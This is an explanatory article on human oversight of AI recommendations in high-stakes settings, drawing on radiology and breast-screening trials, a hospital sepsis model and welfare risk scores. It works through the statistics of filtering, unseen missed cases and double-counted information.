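# Human oversight of AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions

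## What a human overseer of machine recommendations is meant to do

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system's outputs and intervene when the outputs are wrong, to reduce harm. It matters most where software advises and a person decides, for example, whether a patient needs surgery, a defendant goes free before trial, a benefit claim deserves an investigation, or a vehicle on a screen is a military target. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, while a person keeps the formal power to decide. The operator is the person who accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation.

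For example, a patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall, and the staff take a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head, a stack of X-ray slices through the skull. Before a radiologist opens the scan, a program checks the slices for bleeding inside the skull, marks any suspicious region and moves the scan up the reading list. The radiologist then reads the scan, decides whether to agree with the program, and signs a report. The radiologist is the operator here, and a report that differs from the program's finding is an override.

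Such tools are attractive for their speed, because a head scan takes minutes to read but may wait hours for a reader. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, cite earlier measurements of about eight and a half minutes to read a scan without abnormalities and 13 to 14 minutes to read one with a bleed, while the average time from the doctor's order to the final report was 5.9 hours. In the 375 patients of *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, the tool produced a result after an average of 11.9 minutes and the radiologists after 70.9 minutes. But a faster result need not mean a faster report. According to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, Savage and colleagues followed 9,954 scans at a single centre, where reports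 took about two and a half hours and radiologists found about 99% of the bleeds, with or without the tool.

### From scan to recommendation

Several steps lie between the patient and the flag on the radiologist's screen, and each can go wrong.

The first is data collection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the head-CT case, and in its version the tool receives the image slices, the scanner settings and sometimes a little clinical information about the patient. The next is the choice of features. A feature is a measured fact about a case that a model uses as input, such as age, a lab value or a vehicle's speed. The developers of a risk score for courts might pick age and number of past arrests from a long file. An image model takes in brightness values and learns during training which patterns go with bleeding (fresh blood is denser than brain tissue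 and looks brighter on the scan), so its developers mostly choose which kinds of data to feed in. They may leave out the patient's earlier scans, or the fact that the patient takes blood thinners.

The choice of what the operator sees is separate from feature selection, which determines what the model uses. A radiologist can normally look at the full scan, the patient's record and previous images, regardless of which of these the model used. Independent information is anything the operator knows about the case from a source other than the system.

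Next the model turns the features into a score, say a 0.83 probability of bleeding. The system flags the case if the score is above a threshold that someone has set. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. The system can also use the scores to rank the reading list. Filtering means determining which cases reach the operator, and in what order. In the hospital it affects only the order, since a radiologist eventually reads every scan. In other settings, a low score can mean that nobody looks at the case.

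The screen may show a flag, a probability, a coloured overlay or box around the suspect region, and even a draft report. Gaube and colleagues list conditions that make these outputs unreliable: a patient who moved in the scanner, traces of earlier surgery, calcium deposits that resemble blood, and a scanner or patient population unlike those in the training data. The display may not indicate any of these conditions. Unless the vendor has added a quality warning, a score of 0.1 looks the same on a blurred scan as on a clean one.

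### How often a flag is right

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* describes a tool that ran successfully on 432 of 435 consecutive head scans from a trauma emergency department. Two radiologists later reviewed the scans, using the clinical records and final diagnoses, to determine which patients had bled.

Of the 432 patients, 52 had a bleed, so the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present, was 12%. The tool flagged 51 of the 52, giving it a sensitivity, the share of true cases detected, of 98.1%. It also flagged 39 of the 380 patients without a bleed, a false-positive rate of 10.3%. With so few bleeds, the sensitivity is a rough figure, and one more miss would have lowered it to 96.2%.

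These numbers also determine how much a radiologist should trust a flag. The tool raised 90 flags, of which 51 (57%) were right. That share depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a hospital used the same tool on 1,000 patients, of whom only ten had a bleed. The tool would find nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 100 patients without a bleed, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. Repeated false alarms wear out the radiologist's attention and can feed algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. A tool that is nearly always right carries the opposite risk of automation bias, in which the operator follows its wrong advice or misses a problem because the system raised no alert.

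Khoruzhaya and colleagues compared tools and radiologists on a larger scale, in 67 medical organisations in Moscow between 2022 and 2024. Experts checked 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 showed bleeding. Three commercial tools, each covering part of the sample, together missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms. The radiologists, who could consult the tools' results, missed 12 bleeds and raised 4 false alarms. They caught all 45 bleeds that the tools missed, and the tools had flagged all 12 that the radiologists failed to report. Using the tools was optional, so in those 12 cases the radiologist may have rejected the flag or never looked at it.

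The result is encouraging evidence that doctors can act as a check on software, but the study has limitations. It had no group of radiologists working without the tools, so it cannot show that the tools helped them. The experts who decided the correct answers could also see both the radiologists' reports and the tools' output, which may have influenced their judgments.

### What is left for the person to decide

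*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the head-CT case, the scanner and the software acquire the images and sort the list, and the model analyses the images. The radiologist selects the diagnosis, and the clinical staff act on it, for example by making an urgent call to a neurosurgeon.

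An organisation can automate almost all the gathering and analysis of information and still truthfully say that a person makes every decision. How meaningful that claim is depends on what information the person had. A radiologist with the whole scan open can redo the analysis, but a caseworker who approves a fraud investigation from a one-page summary sees only what software has gathered and interpreted.

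The usual terms for the operator's position blur this difference. A human is in the loop when a recommendation takes effect only after that person acts on it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself under the supervision of a person who can switch it off or change how it behaves. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI, says that on-the-loop supervisors are not expected to step in before an error occurs, so correction comes afterwards. One tool can put the same person in both positions. The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis, because no report goes out unsigned, but on the loop for the reading list, which the software reorders without prior approval. The radiologist can change the order back, provided he or she has some reason to think it wrong.

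In either position the operator needs situational awareness. The psychologist Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies quote, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. For the radiologist, perception is seeing the bright patch, comprehension is recognising it as fresh blood rather than calcium, and projection is expecting the bleed to grow over the coming hours and press on the brain. A coloured box around the patch helps the radiologist see it, but does little to help them understand it if they do not know that the patient had brain surgery last week.

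The National Academies extend the idea of situational awareness to the AI system itself. They consider it critical for oversight that people understand how the system is performing, how it is likely to perform next, and what information it has. They also cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, from military aviation and other fields, where situational awareness predicted performance. This count does not show how much awareness an overseer of AI needs, or which facts it has to include.

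### Oversight as an assigned job

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation names these people, trains them and gives them a place in its procedures. By this definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe, so having a person at the end of the process does not by itself count as success.

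Oversight can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, radiologists go back to an unsorted list when the image server breaks down. The second is error detection, which means noticing a wrong output and deciding whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Synergy requires the operator to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. It can easily fail to appear, as it did at the centre that Savage and colleagues studied, where the tool brought radiologists no significant improvement.

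Gaube and colleagues also divide the work among three layers of people. In the real-time layer, the radiologist corrects the output for the patient at hand. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review many cases at once, perhaps weekly or monthly. They can spot problems that no single scan would reveal, such as a tool that has become less accurate since a software update or does worse for one group of patients, and can have the tool retrained or suspended. In the compliance layer, compliance officers and regulators check the system against device law, professional standards and contracts, and can order retraining or withdraw certification. The layers depend on each other, since a radiologist who notices a run of similar misses can correct each one but has to report them upwards to get the tool fixed.

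The framework is for planning oversight, and the evidence supporting it comes from planning exercises. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Filling in a template can reveal such gaps in a plan, but it does not measure how many errors the overseers would catch.

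Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an individual overseer needs to meet. The first is causal power, the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default. The second is epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, though not perfect knowledge, to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, which exhaustion or a very dull task can destroy. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning a real wish to reduce the risk. Their example of someone who lacks such intentions is a racist overseer of university admissions who has full power and knowledge but uses them to mark down applicants of colour.

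On their account, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible (they leave legal liability aside). An operator who had no way of knowing about an error was therefore not an effective safeguard, and does not deserve moral blame for missing it. Naming such an operator as the safeguard only ensures that there is someone to take the blame.

The other three conditions depend on epistemic access. A radiologist with full authority to override a recommendation will not use it on a scan that looks fine. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three requirements: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and the overseer has to interpret it correctly. (Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both papers, so the agreement between them is not independent support.) Better screens and training can improve noticing and interpretation,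 but they will not help if the information never reaches the overseer.

Software that selects cases for the overseer can increase or reduce what the overseer knows. Sterz and colleagues count preselection among the aids to epistemic access. In their hiring example, a tool sets aside the applicants whom the AI system has plainly evaluated fairly, which gives the overseer more time for the rest. This helps as long as the tool sorts correctly. When it wrongly sets an applicant aside, the overseer knows less about that applicant than they would have without the tool.

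*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) identified the underlying difficulty in factories and cockpits. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge argued that if the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human monitor cannot tell which decisions to accept and so has "an impossible task".

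Head CT is a partial exception to the irony, because radiologists can still read a scan without help. In Moscow they were able to find the 45 bleeds that the tools had missed because they received every scan, flagged or not, with the original images alongside the software's markings. Many operators of decision-support systems see only the cases that the system flags and the facts that it selects about them, so they may be unable to catch its errors.

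## Cases the system never shows the operator

The Moscow radiologists received every scan, but many organisations buy a decision-support system so that their staff do not have to look at every case. The simplest filter closes every case that scores below the threshold, for instance by reporting a scan as normal.

Triage can sort cases into more than two routes. A breast-screening programme might have two radiologists read the highest-scoring scans, one read the middle group and none read the lowest group.

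A ranked queue can keep cases from the operator even though it formally leaves every case open. Suppose 120 cases arrive each day, the staff can check 100, and the software puts the highest scores at the top. The 20 lowest cases stay in the queue, and the next day higher-scoring arrivals go ahead of them. After a month about 600 cases are waiting, and the staff will never reach many of them unless arrivals fall or the organisation hires more people. The queue then works as a cutoff that nobody chose and that moves with the workload. A shorter wait can have the same effect when a case is urgent, because a radiologist who opens a head scan ten hours late may find the bleed too late to treat it.

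Ranking can greatly help the people ranked highest. ICT&Health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* describes a programme in which Mirai, a model that estimates breast cancer risk, flagged 525 women, about 12.7% of those screened. Radiologists offered to read their mammograms immediately, and the diagnostic evaluation took about an hour instead of several weeks. A woman with cancer whom Mirai ranked low gained nothing from this, and she would wait longer if the urgent readings took up the radiologists' time.

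### The ceiling on what the operator can find

When the operator sees only flagged cases, a true case has to get through two steps. The filter must flag it, and the operator must then recognise it. Let s be the filter's sensitivity and d the share of flagged true cases that the operator detects. Then:

joint sensitivity = s × d

Better training, more time and clearer screens can raise d, but because d cannot exceed 1, they cannot raise the joint sensitivity above s, the sensitivity of the filter.

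In an invented example, a filter screens 100,000 scans, of which 500 are true cases, and an operator sees only the scans it flags. The filter has a sensitivity of 94% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the operator detects 90% of the true cases it flags. The filter flags 470 of the 500 true cases and 4,975 of the 99,500 others, so the operator receives 5,445 scans. The operator finds 423 true cases and misses 47. The remaining 30 are among the 94,555 scans that nobody opens. The joint sensitivity is 84.6%, and even a flawless operator could not raise it above 94%.

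Because d covers only the cases that the filter lets through, the formula works even if the filter's and the operator's errors are related. A test in which the operator reads every case can therefore give the wrong value for d. If the filter tends to miss the faint and difficult cases, the remaining cases are easier, and the operator will do better on them than on the full set.

In a different design, the operator reads every scan and the software only marks the suspicious ones. The joint sensitivity is then s × d + (1 − s) × u, where u is the share of unmarked true cases that the operator finds alone. Suppose u is 70%, lower than d because these are cases the software missed. The operator then finds 21 of the 30 unmarked cases.

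| | Operator sees flagged scans only | Operator reads every scan, with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read | 5,445 | 100,000 |
| True cases found | 423 | 444 |
| True cases seen and missed | 47 | 56 |
| True cases never shown | 30 | 0 |

This design is not limited to 94%, but the operator must read 94,555 more scans to find 21 more true cases, or about 4,500 scans for each additional case. The gain also depends on how carefully the operator looks at unmarked scans, since marks can draw attention away from everything else. An operator who skims the unmarked scans has a u close to zero and finds few more cases than the filter would have allowed.

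### Why a review of flagged cases cannot reveal the filter's misses

Suppose the hospital in the example tests its system by asking a second radiologist to reread the 5,445 flagged scans. This radiologist may find some of the 47 cases the first one missed, but none of the 30 the filter cleared, because the reread doesn't include those scans. This problem is partial verification, in which reviewers establish the truth for only some cases and the system's output determines which ones.

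The flagged scans show how often a flag is right (470 out of 5,445, or 8.6%), but calculating the filter's sensitivity also requires the number of true cases it missed. The flagged scans would look the same whether the filter had missed 30 cases or 300.

Other statistics can make the problem harder to notice. In the example, 99.97% of the cleared scans are normal, but true cases are so rare that a filter clearing scans at random would reach 99.5%. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same effect in the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Doctors diagnose it by counting plasma cells, which may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a bone marrow sample. A model can therefore reach a high overall accuracy by classifying the other cells correctly while doing badly on plasma cells. Gitau adds that an average can hide failure on one subtype,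 such as the abnormal plasma cells most common in aggressive disease. Likewise, a filter with 94% sensitivity could miss nearly every case of one rare tumour.

To learn about the unflagged cases, someone has to check some of them, preferably a random sample. The sample must be large because only 30 of the 94,555 unflagged scans are missed cases. If a reviewer draws n scans, each missed case has a 1 − n/94,555 chance of being left out, and the chance that all 30 are left out is roughly (1 − n/94,555)^30. For a sample of 1,000, that chance is 73%, so the check will probably find nothing. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the reviewer must check about 9,000 scans, far more than the 5,445 flagged scans that the operator reads.

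The figure of 9,000 scans assumes a reviewer who recognises every true case. A reviewer who recognises 90% would need about 10,000. A sample of 9,000 would also contain only about three misses on average, too few to estimate the filter's sensitivity with any precision.

Finding no missed cases in a small sample is weak evidence that a filter works well. If a reviewer checks 1,000 unflagged scans and finds no true case, the filter could still have missed as many as 280 cases among all the unflagged scans, at the usual 95% confidence level. Its sensitivity would then be about 63% instead of 94%. Routine random checks of this size can detect a filter that has broken down, but not one that has become moderately worse.

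Some of the missing information emerges later. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Often the woman has noticed a symptom, so the discovery does not depend on the filter. But an interval cancer does not always mean the screening was wrong, because the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). The number of interval cancers can also understate the number of missed cancers, since a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms before the next screening.

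A filter's measured performance can depend on which cancers are used to test it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of a commercial mammography model. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening, the shares were 45.0% and 44.5%. A hospital that tested the two versions only on cancers its radiologists had caught would have seen a clear improvement, without learning that the newer version was no better at flagging the cancers they had missed.

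### The case for filtering

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes screening programmes such as Germany's, where two radiologists interpret each mammogram. The work means reading hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer, and the programmes are short of radiologists. Filtering cases will not make up for all the missing staff, as the Royal College of Radiologists warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* about EDITH, a British trial of AI-assisted breast screening. But it can let the available readers spend their time on the images where they are most likely to find cancer.

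Human readers also miss cancers when they review every image. A tired reader who has seen a long run of normal images can overlook a visible tumour. Even with two readers for each mammogram, Germany's screening programme detected only about 70 to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

In the invented example, an operator who read all 100,000 scans without help would have to detect more than 84.6% of the true cases to do better than the filtered design. If fatigue reduced the operator's sensitivity to 80%, they would find 400 cases, 23 fewer than with the filter, after reading 18 times as many scans. The 30 hidden cases are a loss, but fatigue from reading every scan may cause the operator to miss more than 30 additional cases.

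Some evidence suggests that software can outperform a single human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms (5.7% against 4.8%). Both sensitivities look low partly because the long follow-up includes cancers that may not have been visible on the scan.

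The second half of that project shows why a threshold needs to be rechecked after it is set. The researchers ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases, without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibration. With the old threshold, a live filter would have sent radiologists a different share of cases than its designers intended.

### What the breast-screening trials tested

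The best evidence on AI triage comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and sent those that scored 10 to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the total reading workload fell by 44%.

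*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The main question was whether the lighter reading schedule would miss more cancers. In the two years after screening, doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

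The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, met that condition. The press reported a 12% reduction, but the interval also includes no difference and a small increase, so the trial does not establish that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

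Radiologists in the AI group detected 338 of 420 cancers at screening (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. This is some evidence that the software did not mostly add harmless findings, which would raise sensitivity without helping anyone.

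In MASAI, however, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test withholding cases from human review. It resembles the design in which the software marks cases and the operator sees them all. The trial also introduced the triage and the marks together, so its results do not show how much each contributed. The results may not apply in other countries either. Kalyan Sivasailam, the head of an Indian radiology AI company, told reporters that Sweden has standardised equipment and experienced radiologists, whereas image quality in India varies greatly between hospitals.

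Denmark's capital region uses a similar scheme in routine care. Before November 2021, two radiologists read every mammogram. Since then, a single experienced radiologist has read the roughly 70% that the software rates as lowest risk, and the reading workload has fallen by 33.4%, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after the change, while false positives fell. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared women screened before and after the change without random assignment, so other differences between the two periods may have contributed to the results.

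AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and tested a strategy that let the software clear some scans without a radiologist reading them. The trial, summarised in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Under the AI strategy, the software classified 19,917 low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with AI support.

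The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard strategy, and needed 63.6% fewer readings. It also called back more women for further tests (5.5% versus 4.8%), an increase larger than the limit the researchers had set in advance.

The standard strategy covered every examination, so the researchers could see which cancers the filter had missed. The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The software had cleared 11 of them, so its sensitivity as a filter was 95.6%. Radiologists using the AI strategy found 228 of the remaining 241, or 94.6%. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint sensitivity of 90.5%, against 78.6% for two unaided radiologists using the standard strategy. The filter capped the AI strategy's sensitivity at 95.6%, which was still well above the standard strategy's result.

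These percentages are too favourable to both strategies because they exclude cancers that both missed, and nobody knows how many there were. The trial did not assess interval cancers, and unaided radiologists, who missed 54 of the known cancers, were the only check on the cleared scans.

The extra detections came from the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read with AI support, since the filter can't reveal a tumour by clearing a scan. A clinic could keep that support and have someone read the cleared scans too, but this would mean reading nearly 20,000 more examinations to find perhaps 11 more cancers. Nine of those 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a layered image of the breast from several X-rays, so the clinic might get most of the benefit by reading only the cleared tomosynthesis scans.

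The missed cancers would be hard to detect in ordinary use, without the trial's parallel double reading. A clinic that checked 1,000 of the 19,917 cleared examinations at random would have had a 57% chance of finding none of the 11 cancers.

### A hospital sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American maker of electronic medical records, sells a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 or 20 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Nurses and doctors still see patients without an alert, unlike mammograms that a system has cleared. They can therefore find cases the model misses, but are less likely to do so the more they wait for an alert before considering sepsis.

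Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on close to 40,000 hospital stays. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model gave no alert for 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

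The discrepancy arose partly because Epic had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. The AUC was 87% when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model had probably been inferring doctors' suspicions from their orders, so it was of little use for patients whom the doctors had not yet suspected of having sepsis.

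Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 82 to 92%, compared with 65 to 84% for the first version on the same patients. It also did better than the first version when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, with an AUC of 80 to 90%. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

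Hospitals using the new version still face a hard choice of threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would need a threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37, and only 13 to 26% of the flagged patients would have sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model on 198,494 encounters at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. The alerts therefore could not influence who got tested and treated, which makes this a cleaner test than one in a hospital already using the model. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases but also flagged 19.3% of the patients without sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about nine patients to find one true case.

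Some patients never get a usable score in time. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour. These excluded patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients therefore means detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases.

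Even that total leaves out some patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition that counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If neither the software nor the doctors noticed a patient's sepsis, the study classified the patient as not having sepsis and the missing alert as correct.

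## Facts missing from the cases it does show

A case that gets past the filter can still lack facts the operator needs to judge it. A fact may be missing because nobody measured it or because the model did not use it. The model may also have used a fact that the screen leaves out or shows in an altered form.

Facts about a case can go unmeasured. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records on child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. A family that has had little contact with these services has few records. In the period studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), 7.5% of reports had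 no score because the county had too little information.

Hotline workers also hear facts that the model does not use. A caller may describe what happened that morning, but the model uses only the administrative records.

In the Netherlands, officials who checked childcare-benefit applications lacked facts that a risk model had used. The tax authority used the model from 2013 to select applications for checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, and the civil servants who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. They therefore could not tell when nationality had raised a score, or correct for it. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The model was only one of the causes, since officials also demanded the full benefit back over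 small errors.

A summary can include a fact but alter it. The UK Home Office has tested a language model that summarizes asylum interview transcripts for the caseworkers who decide the claims. Such a summary could turn "I think it was in March" into "in March". A caseworker who later finds a document dated April might then conclude that the applicant lied.

The remedy depends on the kind of gap. If nobody measured the fact, someone has to visit the family or order the test. If a summary is doubtful, the caseworker can check it against the transcript. If the model left a fact out, the operator can supply it, but only if they know the model omitted it.

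### One fact, counted once or twice

Suppose a child's score means a 70% risk of serious harm, and the hotline worker learns that a grandmother has moved in to look after the child. Among families that have the same model inputs, a grandmother has moved in with 10% of those where harm would follow and 70% of those where it would not.

If the model did not use this fact, the worker should lower the risk to 25%. Out of 1,000 families with a 70% score, 700 are heading for harm and 300 are not. A grandmother has moved in with 70 of the 700 and 210 of the 300, so harm would follow in 70 of these 280 families, or one in four. In odds form, a 70% risk is 7 to 3, and dividing by seven gives 1 to 3, or 25%.

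If the model did use the fact about the grandmother, the 70% already accounts for it. The score would have been about 94% without her. A worker who lowers the 70% further counts the same fact twice.

Both mistakes are costly. The table shows the errors among 100 families that have a 70% score and a grandmother in the home.

| The worker's decision | Model left the fact out (true risk 25%) | Model included the fact (true risk 70%) |
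|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk and does not investigate | 25 missed cases | 70 missed cases |
| Keeps the score and investigates | 75 needless investigations | 30 needless investigations |

A worker who does not know the model's features cannot tell which column applies. Averaging the two figures gives about 48%, which is too high for one column and too low for the other.

A list of the model's features helps, but it may not show whether the score already accounts for a fact. The model might have no entry for the grandmother and still use the number of adults in the home, which carries part of the same information. The right figure then lies somewhere between 25% and 70%. An image model has no list of named facts, so a radiologist who recognises the traces of old surgery on a head scan cannot look up whether the score already allows for them.

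There is evidence that experts do count shared information twice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who studied radiologists working with AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes could be corrected, it would be best to give most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

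Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled mathematically how AI advice affects an operator's decisions. In their model, advice helps by adding new information and harms when the operator misuses it, so decisions get worse whenever the harm exceeds the benefit. They define overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the operator knows, and they assume the operator treats the advice as entirely independent.

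When the system's information overlaps little with the operator's, the operator benefits even from a weak system. With moderate overlap, a weak system makes the operator's decisions worse, and only a much better one helps. With a great deal of overlap, assisting the operator is never the best option, and the operator should decide alone until the system is good enough to decide alone. A system trained on the same records that the operator reads could therefore be accurate and still make the operator's decisions worse. Amin and colleagues assume, but do not test, that the operator never learns to allow for the overlap, and these results depend on that assumption.

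### What independent information is worth

An operator's own knowledge matters for oversight only if it can improve on the recommendation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give a way to measure this. Let R be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the information in question. The value of a piece of independent information is then:

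value = R(recommendation and independent information) − R(recommendation alone)

In the grandmother example, if a missed case and a needless investigation count equally as errors, the best policy with the score alone is to investigate all 1,000 families with a 70% score, which leads to 300 needless investigations. If the model left out whether a grandmother lives with the family, a worker who knows this can drop the 280 families that live with one. The worker then misses 70 cases and investigates 90 families needlessly, for a total of 160 errors, or 140 fewer than with the score alone. If the model already included this fact, the worker's knowledge of it prevents no additional errors.

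The value of knowing the fact also depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a missed case is ten points, dropping the 280 families would bring a penalty of 700 points, while investigating them all would bring one of 210. The worker should then investigate every family with or without the fact, so knowing it has no value, even though it lowers the estimated risk from 70% to 25%.

Because the definition assumes ideal use, it gives the most the operator could gain. Guo and colleagues estimate this value from past cases by training one program to predict the outcome from the recorded decisions and another to predict it from the decisions and the extra information. The estimated value is the difference in payoff between the two programs. The method needs cases with a known outcome and a written record of the extra information, so it cannot value something a nurse noticed at the bedside but didn't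 write down.

The researchers applied the method to chest X-rays, using five image models and radiologists' written reports. The task was to predict abnormal results on two blood tests that indicate heart trouble. All five models contained information missing from the reports, but the reports also contained information missing from every model, so in this case the radiologists had something to add when checking the software.

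The second case was less encouraging. In an earlier experiment, 5,524 people had judged whether videos were genuine or faked, with and without a model's help. The model's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's judgements captured about 15% before they saw the model's prediction and only about 30% afterwards, so they made little use of it. People and the model also relied on different facts. For example, people could have gained more than the model from paying attention to a flickering face.

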